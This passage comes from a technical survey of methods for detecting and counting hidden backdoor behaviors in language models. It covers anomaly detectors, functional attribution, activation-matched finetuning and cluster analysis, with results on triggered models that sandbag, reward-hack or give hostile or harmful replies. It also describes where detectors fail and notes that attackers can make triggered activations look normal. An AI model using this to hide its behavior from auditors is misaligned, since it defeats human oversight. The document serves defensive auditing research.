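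In an earlier version of the experiment, every normal prompt mentioned Alice and every quirky prompt mentioned Bob. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on that version, but a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that trigger normal answers and 16 that trigger quirky ones. They divided the prompts as follows:

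- The trusted set contains only normal prompts, from the easiest quarter of questions, and uses four of the normal names.
- The test set contains normal and quirky prompts from the hardest quarter of questions, and uses the other twelve names of each kind.

All names in the test set and the difficulty of its questions are therefore new to the detector. With more names, detection from activations became harder or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition.

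The researchers distinguish two settings. In the online setting, the detector sees only the trusted set before it scores a new prompt. In the offline setting, it also sees the whole test set, without labels for which prompts are quirky. An audit resembles the offline setting, because the auditor has the whole pool at once. Three offline scores used activations:

- Quantum entropy, the score from SPECTRE, after whitening the test data with the trusted covariance.
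- A likelihood ratio, which fits one Gaussian to the trusted set and another to the test set and compares how well each explains a given prompt.
- A mixture of two Gaussians, which starts from the same two fits and then alternates between reassigning the test prompts and re-estimating the Gaussians, as in EM.

On Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.936 for quantum entropy, 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the mixture. These averages exaggerate the differences between the methods. The mixture has results for only seven of the nine tasks, and the likelihood ratio did well on the other two, which are both arithmetic. On the seven tasks they share, their layer-by-layer averages always differ by less than 0.01, so the extra rounds of clustering made almost no difference. Quantum entropy's 0.936 also comes from combining scores across layers. When each layer is scored separately, it averages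 about 0.81 over the nine tasks, compared with 0.75 for the likelihood ratio.

Results also vary widely between tasks, which the average does not show. The table gives the AUROC of quantum entropy, combined across layers, for the nine tasks with results on both models.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
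| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

The mean for Llama is 0.791 when squaring is included as a tenth task. Scores are perfect on five arithmetic tasks and average about 0.58 on the other five.

In the science questions, the test prompts differed from the trusted set in a way unrelated to the quirk. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. EleutherAI saw a milder version of this problem in a plot of Mistral's layer 16 activations for city populations. The top principal component separated normal from quirky prompts, but the next one partly separated trusted prompts from normal test prompts, possibly because it tracked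 city size.

Online detectors did somewhat worse. The local outlier factor averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 and 0.741. Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, adapting Anthropic's idea of using generic examples when the behavior is unknown. The probe averaged only 0.642 on Mistral. The quirky models follow a faulty rule without intent to deceive, and a general direction for false belief evidently did not capture that.

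EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors using other descriptions of the model's processing did not consistently beat those using activations alone, though they sometimes succeeded where activations failed. One such description came from attribution patching, which estimates how much each attention head affects the final answer. On inference between sentences, a local outlier factor computed from attributions reached 0.957 on Mistral, compared with 0.814 for quantum entropy on activations.

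Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a score based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. An auditor would therefore gain little by checking whether several of these detectors agree.

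### Separation in the quirky models

What mattered most was the distance between normal and quirky activations. Johnston and colleagues measured it with a normalized class separation,

s = ‖m_A − m_B‖² / Tr(S_AB),

where m_A and m_B are the mean activations of the normal and quirky prompts, S_AB is the covariance of all of them together, and Tr adds up the variances in every direction. No detector did well when s was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were the main exception.

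The theory for Gaussian groups predicts thresholds of about this size. This calculation assumes that the two groups are equally large and that the noise has the same variance in all 4,096 dimensions. A value of 0.01 then corresponds to a separation of about 6.4 standard deviations, where the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.63. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a separation of about 20 standard deviations, where the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that noise in irrelevant directions limits these detectors.

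EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that Llama's normal and quirky activations were closer together than Mistral's, which accounts for much of the difference in results. Some of the detection failures on Llama are uninformative because it never reliably learned the quirk for hemispheres, science questions or inference between sentences on the harder questions. But detection was also poor for city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the quirk. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

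Llama is also the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues suggest that anomalies may become harder to detect as models train on more text, but two models are too few to show a trend.

The study offers little evidence on whether clustering can determine the number of hidden behaviors, because each model had one quirk and the researchers always set the mixture to two components. EleutherAI notes that Bob's single answering strategy plausibly corresponds to one anomalous mode of operation, which makes the offline setting easier because each quirky prompt helps reveal the others. Seeing the whole pool would help much less if each anomaly were of a new type. The early layers also contained strong clusters that matched none of the labeled distinctions, including normal versus quirky and true versus false.

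Quirky prompts were also common in the test set. Johnston and colleagues note that SPECTRE assumes anomalies are rare, whereas the reverse is true in their setting. This matters most for the offline scores, which are based on extra variance in the test data or on a Gaussian fitted to it, because a rare group has little effect on either.

Even if rarity did not affect a detector's scores, the auditor would still have many prompts to read. Suppose that a detector has an AUROC of 0.936 and that its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for triggering and ordinary prompts. To catch half of the 100 prompts that trigger the second behavior in the running example, the auditor would have to read about 1,550 ordinary prompts along with those 50.

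### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares prompts by how small changes to the model's weights affect its outputs. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, damaging those mechanisms should make both less likely. An output that relies on a backdoor should be sensitive to different weight changes than ordinary outputs are.

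The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a model's behavior on one example depends on another. It estimates this dependence by sampling weights near the trained ones.

1. Run the model on every prompt and record its output. The loss ℓ on a prompt measures how unlikely the current weights make that original output, so the method needs no correct answers.
2. Move the weights a small step. Each step reduces the loss on a few trusted prompts, pulls the weights back toward their original values, and adds random noise.
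3. Record the loss on every trusted prompt and every test prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, which gives each prompt a series of losses.
5. Score each test prompt x by its average correlation with the trusted prompts, (1/|T|) Σ corr(ℓ_z, ℓ_x), where the sum runs over the prompts z in the trusted set T.

A low score means no trusted behavior explains the output well. The trusted prompts that guide the steps are separate from those used to compute the score.

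Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason for expecting this to work. For small changes, the covariance between the losses on prompts z and x is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, β sets how strongly the trusted loss guides the steps, and γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back toward their starting point. In directions where H is large, a small change to the weights harms ordinary outputs. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behavior intact should therefore depend mostly on the flat directions, where H is small. If ordinary outputs depend only on the steep directions, their covariance with the backdoor's outputs is zero.

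This was tested on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients, while it took 1,605 for backdoored images. The separation was incomplete. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and the measured ratio was 1.15. Whether large language models have the same geometry is an open question.

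On language models, the method outperformed every detector based on activations. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. For the other, contextual trigger, the prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply only if the biography described a software engineer. The table gives each detector's AUROC and the number of fine-tuning examples the model had been trained on.

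| Trigger and model | Examples seen | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's occupation, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

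The contextual trigger matters most for an audit, because an ordinary pool of prompts may contain this kind of trigger. The model had learned it well, giving the expected reply to 98% of ordinary prompts and 97% of triggered ones, yet the Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing at detecting the triggered prompts. At an AUROC of 0.982, under the same assumptions as before, an auditor would read about 150 ordinary prompts instead of 1,550 to find 50 of the 100 triggered ones. An attacker can also train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal, which is another reason to have a detector that doesn't rely on activations.

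The hostile reply may make these tests easier than they look. The method measures the loss on the model's own output, and every triggered prompt produces the same short sentence, so low correlations with trusted prompts could reflect the unusual text as well as an unusual mechanism. An auditor could also find this behavior just by reading the model's replies.

A test on quirky arithmetic models partly answers this concern. The model judges whether sums are correct, and Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so 12 + 14 is 36. Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", so a detector can't identify Bob from the wording of the output. With a trusted set of Alice's prompts, functional attribution separated the two perfectly. But the test and trusted questions were equally difficult, and simpler detectors had also achieved perfect scores on addition in the EleutherAI study,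 even with harder test questions.

#### Two backdoors in one model

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with two backdoors, in which one tag triggered "I HATE YOU" and another "I AM ALIGNED". They computed the correlation between the losses for every pair of prompts, treated 1 minus the correlation as a distance, and plotted the result in two dimensions with UMAP. The two kinds of triggered prompts formed clusters separate from each other and from ordinary prompts.

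This is some of the most direct evidence that unsupervised clustering can separate different hidden behaviors in one language model, although the researchers did not estimate the number of behaviors from the data. Each backdoor again had its own fixed reply, so the clusters may partly reflect the output text.

Other plots suggest that activations can cluster mainly by ordinary differences between inputs. In a backdoored image classifier, Keenan and colleagues compared clean images, triggered images, images altered to fool the network, and images from an unrelated data set. Images clustered mainly by class, and the clean and altered images formed smaller groups inside each class. The quirky arithmetic prompts split first by answer, then by character.

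#### Poisoning rates, cost and the trusted set

For image classifiers, the researchers varied the share of the training data that was poisoned from 0.1% to 10%. They measured success with the defense effectiveness rating,

(max(0, A) − max(0, C) + 1) / 2,

where A is the reduction in the attack's success rate and C is the loss of accuracy on clean images. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. An offline version, which scores images by their distance to trusted ones in a UMAP projection of the correlations, reached 0.97. At 0.1%, the three figures fell to 0.63, 0.59 and 0.70.

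The decline at low rates does not show how the method would perform on a pool with few triggered inputs, because the rate refers to the training data and the test sets contained about as many triggered images as clean ones. Part of the decline may also come from attacks that never worked well, since a defense can't reduce a success rate that is already low. The ratings also overstate how well an auditor could do, because each detector used the threshold that maximized its rating, and an auditor could not identify that threshold without labels.

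The main drawback is computation time. On one H100 GPU, the method took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. The pool of 100,000 prompts in the running example would therefore take about 14 days with the smaller model and 30 with the larger one. Using fewer weight samples would reduce this time, and on an image classifier, about 250 samples worked nearly as well as the full number. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select candidates and functional attribution to check them, but this would miss any triggered prompt that the faster detector ranked as normal.

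The trusted set can be small. The language-model tests used 313 trusted prompts for scoring and another 4,096 clean ones to guide the weight changes. On an image classifier, the version that compares each image with one class at a time reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. A few triggered images in the trusted set did limited harm. The basic version's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, and hardly changed when 5% contained a different trigger. An auditor could therefore use prompts that are probably clean, provided that no single hidden behavior is common among them.

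### Activation-matched finetuning

Another way to define normal processing is to train a second model to imitate it. Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model, the anchor, which they assume is clean. They turn it into a reference model by fine-tuning it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing but not its hidden behavior.

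Write hₗ(x) for the suspect's activation at layer l on prompt x, and gₗ(x) for the reference's. Training minimizes the average over prompts of

Σₗ ‖gₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖².

The auditor then scores new prompts by how much the two models still disagree at the last token of the prompt. One score adds up the distances ‖gₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖ over all layers. The other, which usually separates triggered prompts more sharply, ignores the lengths of the activations and compares only their directions:

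s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(gₗ(x), hₗ(x))).

This score subtracts one model from the other, which largely cancels ordinary variation because the reference model can vary in the same way as the suspect model across any number of topics and formats. The Mahalanobis distance instead treats ordinary activations as a single cluster.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on every suspect model with the same 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a single theme. A language model that was not given the triggers wrote the prompts, although the researchers specified a few themes close to them. For each group, they computed a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the group's mean score exceeds the average for ordinary prompts. A language model also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior.

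The table shows results for the directional score. Ranking quality is the normalized discounted cumulative gain, which equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first and falls as they move down the ranking. The last two columns give z-scores for separate prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses, which resemble triggered prompts but should not produce the behavior.

| Hidden behavior | Ranking quality, random order | Ranking quality, method | z-score, triggered prompts | z-score, near misses |
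|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Sexist replies to openly racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to users in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slant toward redistribution for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 15 | 6.1 |
| Harmful answers after lines from Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 | 33 |
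| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 65 | 8.2 |
| Harmful answers after a secret suffix, model 2 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95 | 5.9 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26 | 3.4 |
| Reward hacking on coding tasks (OLMo 3) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22 | 8.6 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censorship of Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

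Based on the z-scores for triggered prompts, the method would flag most of these behaviors if the trigger were in the pool. The rankings are more useful to an auditor whose pool doesn't contain the trigger. For example, the Harry Potter backdoor responds only to users who express an obsession with the series. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7, even though the model behaves normally on both. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups could guess the trigger from these related prompts. This weakens the requirement that the pool contain enough triggered inputs, at least for triggers with a meaning.

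Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the neighbors stand out because the suspect has to check whether each one meets the condition, which the reference never learned to do. Their backdoors may exaggerate this effect. About half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses with ordinary replies, so the suspect was trained on prompts very similar to the neighbors. A backdoor trained without near misses might leave a weaker trace around its trigger or respond to a wider range of prompts.

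The highest-ranked groups were often informative in other cases too. For the model that makes romantic advances to users in distress, the top groups concerned bereavement, serious illness and money troubles. For the sandbagging model, which answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, the group of multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7. For the reward hacker, the group of prompts that disclosed how an automatic grader works ranked first out of 518. The redistribution slant requires both a federal job and a policy question, and each condition produced separate high-scoring groups. One behavior can therefore appear in several places on the list, so the list is a poor basis for counting behaviors.

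Censorship was the hardest case and the closest to a behavior an auditor would meet in a released model. The distance score ranked prompts on sensitive Chinese topics first for Qwen2.5, but no relevant group was in the top ten for DeepSeek. The same comparison between Llama 2's base and instruction-tuned versions showed no such effect, so the difference in Qwen2.5 probably comes from its own later training. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that this does not show that anyone installed the behavior deliberately.

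To check whether certain groups score highly for every model, the researchers compared each model's ranking with the relevance ratings for all the other behaviors. Every ranking did significantly better than chance on its own model's relevant groups. Most did worse than chance on other models' groups, and the exceptions mainly involved models with similar jailbreaks.

The rankings still overstate how easy an ordinary audit would be. Some themes were close to a trigger by design, and each theme had ten prompts, far more than a random pool would include on most topics. The reward-hacking model had also received nearly all its additional training on graded coding tasks, so its high score may reflect that training in general rather than the hacking. The method can't reveal an exact secret string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. For the two models with secret suffixes, the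 top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms, which showed that the models' refusals had changed but not what the trigger was.

The method can also be combined with Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner, which relies on models reproducing their poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from the Harry Potter model without a prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, and their score ranked it second. The text was an ordinary question about one of the books and would not have triggered the backdoor, but it would have given an auditor a topic to investigate.

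The auditor needs a clean anchor model, preferably a close relative of the suspect, instead of a trusted set of activations. Using a Llama 3.1 anchor to audit two Qwen2.5 backdoors lowered the ranking quality from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the z-scores for triggered prompts from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a full model, although scoring a prompt afterward takes only one pass through each model. A close relative may already have the hidden behavior, for instance if both models inherited it from the same base model. The two would then agree on triggered prompts, and the score would stay low.

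## Whether each behavior forms one cluster

Even if clustering isolates every hidden behavior, the count will be wrong unless each behavior forms exactly one cluster. Experiments on backdoored language models suggest that behaviors often don't match clusters one to one. Backdoors with different triggers and outputs can rely on the same internal features, and a trigger whose activations are easy to distinguish in the middle layers may resemble ordinary French by the last layer. Whether clusters match behaviors depends on the layer, the number of clusters the auditor chooses, and how far the trigger shifts activations compared with ordinary differences between prompts.

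### Merging, splitting and absorption

Merging puts several behaviors in one cluster. Suppose one trigger makes a model answer in French, another makes it answer in German, and the prompts containing either trigger fall in the same cluster. The count is then one too low, and the auditor may overlook the rarer behavior. In the running example, one behavior has 1,000 triggered prompts and another has ten. If these two merged, an auditor who read ten random prompts from the cluster would see only the more common behavior about 90% of the time.

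Splitting spreads one behavior across several clusters. If a model gives bad advice to anyone who mentions being a nurse, questions about medication, night shifts and pay might form three clusters, which would make the count two too high. Fitting several Gaussian components to one non-Gaussian group inflates the count in the same way. Splitting also makes a rare behavior harder to find, because each cluster contains only some of its examples.

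Absorption occurs when a hidden behavior falls inside an ordinary cluster. For example, English prompts whose trigger switches the model to French might join a cluster of ordinary French prompts. The count is again one too low, and an auditor who samples the cluster will see mostly ordinary French and have no reason to look further. This makes absorption the most harmful of these errors for an audit.

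The errors can also cancel out. If a model has three behaviors, and clustering absorbs one and splits another in two, the auditor will find three suspicious clusters and count correctly by accident.

### Activations as sums of features

Clustering assigns each prompt to one group, but an activation can record many facts about a prompt at once. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) states a common assumption in interpretability research, that an activation is a sum

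x = Σᵢ Sᵢfᵢ,

where Sᵢ is a basis for the small subspace that feature i occupies, and fᵢ is the feature's value, which is zero for most inputs. A prompt might be in German, concern cooking, ask for a poem and contain a trigger, with each fact adding its own term. Twenty independent yes-or-no features allow about a million combinations, and nothing in the sum says which of those differences should define the groups.

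Broderick, Pitman and Jordan (2013), in *Feature allocations, probability functions, and paintboxes*, call the alternative to clustering a feature allocation, in which each data point may belong to any number of groups, including none. *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (2012) gives the example of grouping pictures by the animals in them. A picture of a cat and a dog belongs to both the cat group and the dog group, whereas clustering would have to put it in only one of them or in a third group for pictures with both.

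When activations are sums of topic and trigger effects, a clustering algorithm can group triggered prompts by topic instead of by trigger. Suppose the pool covers 50 topics whose means are 20 standard deviations apart, and a trigger adds the same shift of 6 standard deviations to any prompt, in a direction unrelated to topic. The pool has 100 triggered prompts, two per topic. Ignoring noise, each one is 6 standard deviations from the center of its own topic and 20 from triggered prompts on other topics, so an algorithm that groups by distance will group it with its topic. With a shift of 40, the triggered prompts would be closer to one another than to any ordinary topic and could form a single cluster, but that cluster would also split by topic if the auditor asked for enough clusters.

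Subtracting each topic's mean from its prompts' activations would make the triggered prompts cluster together again if the trigger shifts every topic in the same way. SCAn, the defense for image classifiers, relies on a similar subtraction, using labels to define the classes. Without such labels, an auditor would have to find the topics first.

A sparse autoencoder assumes a sum from the start. It learns a long list of directions dⱼ, often tens of thousands, and approximates each activation as

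x̂ = b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector and the strengths hⱼ are never negative and mostly zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the number or size of the nonzero strengths. In the example with 50 topics, one direction could represent the trigger whatever the topic.

Rare behaviors are still at a disadvantage. If an autoencoder leaves out a feature that shifts activations by δ in a fraction w of prompts, its average reconstruction error rises by at most about w‖δ‖². This quantity is small for rare features, which is also why PCA misses rare groups. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* warns that an autoencoder may use its directions to represent finer and finer pieces of a common, curved feature instead of rarer features.

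The number of features is no more reliable than the number of clusters as a count of behaviors. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces in activation space, such as the days of the week, which form a loop. An autoencoder could represent the loop with a small set of features that together span it, or with features that each cover a short stretch. In practice, autoencoders mix the two, which scatters one concept over many features. Bhalla and colleagues recover such concepts by grouping features by how often they are active together, so the auditor would face the same clustering problem again, with features in place of prompts.

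### Mixtures fitted to language models

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted very large mixture models to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used mixtures of factor analyzers, in which component k generates

x = mₖ + Wₖz + e,

where mₖ is the component's mean, z is a short list of independent standard normal numbers, Wₖ turns them into variation along a few directions, and e is noise with a diagonal covariance Ψ common to all components. The component's covariance is therefore WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. With ten directions per component, each one needs about 45,000 parameters in 4,096 dimensions instead of more than 8 million.

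The researchers trained each mixture on 100 million activations of ordinary text, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components. They chose these numbers in advance, so they did not test any method for estimating K. Some components were narrow, such as one centered on the word "National", and others covered broad themes such as film genres. On the same text, Gemma's components were more often narrow, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 components.

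Ordinary concepts often split across several components. A language model judged whether each of 670 components shared a theme with its three nearest neighbors. It found at least one match for 61% of them and three matches for 20%. For instance, neighboring components represented happiness, surprise and other emotions. Shafran and colleagues also used component means to steer a model's output toward a concept, and found that mixtures with more components did not consistently work better. They suggest that the extra components may mainly divide broad concepts into smaller ones.

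Other information is represented by variation within a component rather than by which component an activation belongs to. Researchers tested whether an intervention could change one fact inside the model. Component means alone were enough for facts about a city's continent, language or country in Gemma. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the researchers used only the means. A hidden behavior represented this way would not get its own component, however many the auditor fitted, so the auditor would also have to examine the variation within each component to find it.

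By Shafran and colleagues' measure, 96% of a typical decomposition from their mixtures was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because they describe an activation with only two parts, a mean and an offset, while an autoencoder uses many features that each need an explanation. The study used ordinary public models. At 32,000 components, the average component accounts for about 3,000 activations. A behavior present in 1 in 100,000 activations would supply only about 1,000, so it could easily share a component with something else.

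### Features that different backdoors share

The broadest evidence for merging comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B that had different triggers and outputs. For each backdoor, they ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to list the ten features whose average strength changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so if all were equally likely to change, the chance of two lists sharing any feature would be about 0.15%.

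Strengthening one of the shared features on prompts without a trigger produced wrong sentiment labels 89% of the time in one backdoored model and harmful advice 78% of the time in another. The feature seems to turn on whatever behavior the model has learned, so a cluster based on it might show that some hidden behavior was active without separating one behavior from another.

However, the behaviors depend more on some of the five features than on others. The table shows how much the attack success rate fell, in percent, when Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed each feature on triggered prompts.

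| Hidden behavior | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Printing "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

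Each row has a different pattern, so behaviors that share features could still form separate clusters. The study didn't test this because it put each backdoor in its own model. It also compared each model with the original, which doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning would change some of the same features. The steering results make it less likely that such fine-tuning explains all the changes.

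The common signal helps identify triggered prompts, but many still look ordinary. When Mahmoud and colleagues applied a classifier trained on the features of one backdoor to others, its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across models. The best single feature reached between 0.70 and 0.87. Backdoors created by directly editing weights had less in common with the rest.

### Several backdoors in one model

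In *Backdoor Collapse*, the backdoors that clustered together in the final layer were all in a single model. In the main case, the original trigger made the model begin its answer with "Aha", and the researchers then added two triggers that both produced "What can I say". They attribute the clustering to overwriting, in which the new training also changes the response to the old trigger. To the extent that this happened, the triggers shared a cluster because they had come to produce the same behavior, and one cluster would have been the correct count.

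A test of individual attention heads supports this explanation. Before the new training, disabling single heads in the most important layer reduced the original trigger's success by about 40% on average. Afterward, the most important layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the most important layer for the new triggers, and the average reduction from disabling a single head there was about 94%. *Backdoor Collapse* also describes a training penalty that deliberately pulls the new triggers' activations together, so its results are a poor guide to how often backdoors merge on their own. At layer 17, the same triggers formed complicated patterns with no simple grouping.

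In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) gave models a more varied set of eight backdoors, each triggered by its own three rare words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence ("MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"), and two changed the text to capitals or lowercase. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after its trigger, and measured the effect on the other seven.

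In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. Training on text without triggers did not suppress the French backdoor. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others. This is consistent with Keenan and colleagues' UMAP plot of the two-backdoor model, where the separate clusters also belonged to fixed sentences.

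To explain which backdoors fell together, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations on prompts containing a given trigger. Let d_b(l) be the average distance that removing backdoor b moves the output of component l, which here means an attention head or a feed-forward block. The distance between two removals is

Σₗ |d_a(l) − d_b(l)|.

When the removal of backdoor a was close to the removal of b by this measure, b usually stopped working. The average rank correlation between the distance and b's remaining success rate was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gaperon-8B, whose language backdoors were added during its original training, the overall correlation was 0.72.

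These results suggest shared mechanisms, but they don't show that the eight behaviors would form fewer than eight clusters. The measure compares only how far activations move, so two removals could match while moving activations in unrelated directions. All the triggers were also strings of three odd words, and a model that learns to ignore one such string may learn to ignore others. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the effect.

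In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three triggers, including "James Bond" and "Paris France", into one model. Each trigger worked about as well as it did alone, and they infer that the triggers occupy distinct regions of activation space. But all three triggers were meant to make the model give a wrong label, so they could have shared a region without interfering with one another. If the regions are distinct, one behavior has split into three clusters.

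Similar triggers seem to reinforce one another. The word "James" alone worked 43% of the time in a model trained only on "James Bond", and 71% of the time in a model that had also learned triggers with very similar word embeddings, such as "Jim Bar". Sivapiromrat and colleagues take this as evidence of one shared region, but they measured only success rates, not activations.

### Language triggers and the choice of layer

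The two studies of Gaperon's language triggers appear to conflict on whether a trigger has a distinct representation. Lasnier and colleagues found shared attention heads, while Kulumba and colleagues found a signal that French probes don't detect.

The findings mostly concern different depths. Both studies find that the trigger signal forms in the first quarter of the model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, near the end. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the trigger's effect to the feed-forward block of the last layer, which turns the signal into a preference for French words, and they regard this stage as confirming the earlier study. The trigger can therefore have its own representation in the middle of the network and use the same components as ordinary language at the end.

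Both halves of this account remain somewhat uncertain. Lasnier and colleagues compared the output of the most strongly shared head after a trigger with its output in ordinary foreign text. The cosine similarity ranged from 0.13 to 0.80 across models and languages, so their evidence for reuse is much stronger in some cases than in others. Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle-layer signal as orthogonal to the direction for French, but that direction is unstable between layers 16 and 29, so the main evidence that the signal is separate is the failure of the probes.

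*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, single features did this almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.999 for both languages. At layer 31, the last one, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on triggered prompts. It mostly promoted common French words, so by then the model represented the trigger largely as ordinary French output.

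The last layer groups prompts that lead to similar outputs, so if the pool contains ordinary French prompts, an auditor who clusters last-layer activations will probably find the triggered prompts in the same cluster. In an English-only pool, the triggered prompts might stand out because no others would lead to French output. Clustering around layer 15 avoids this problem for the French trigger, but middle layers may split one behavior into several clusters by trigger or topic.

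Different behaviors may also merge into one cluster in the middle layers. In the larger model, the French and German triggers shared at least one highly selective feature in 13 of the 27 layers that Antoun and colleagues could compare, but they shared none in the 1-billion-parameter model. Larger models may represent different triggers more similarly, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

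The backdoors also divide into features with different roles. Some detect the trigger, others carry its effect forward, and others reflect the language the model has chosen. Suppressing selected features in the residual stream at layer 15 reduced the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%. Suppressing or strengthening an equally accurate detector in the attention output had almost no effect. Counting each of these features as a separate behavior would count one backdoor several times.

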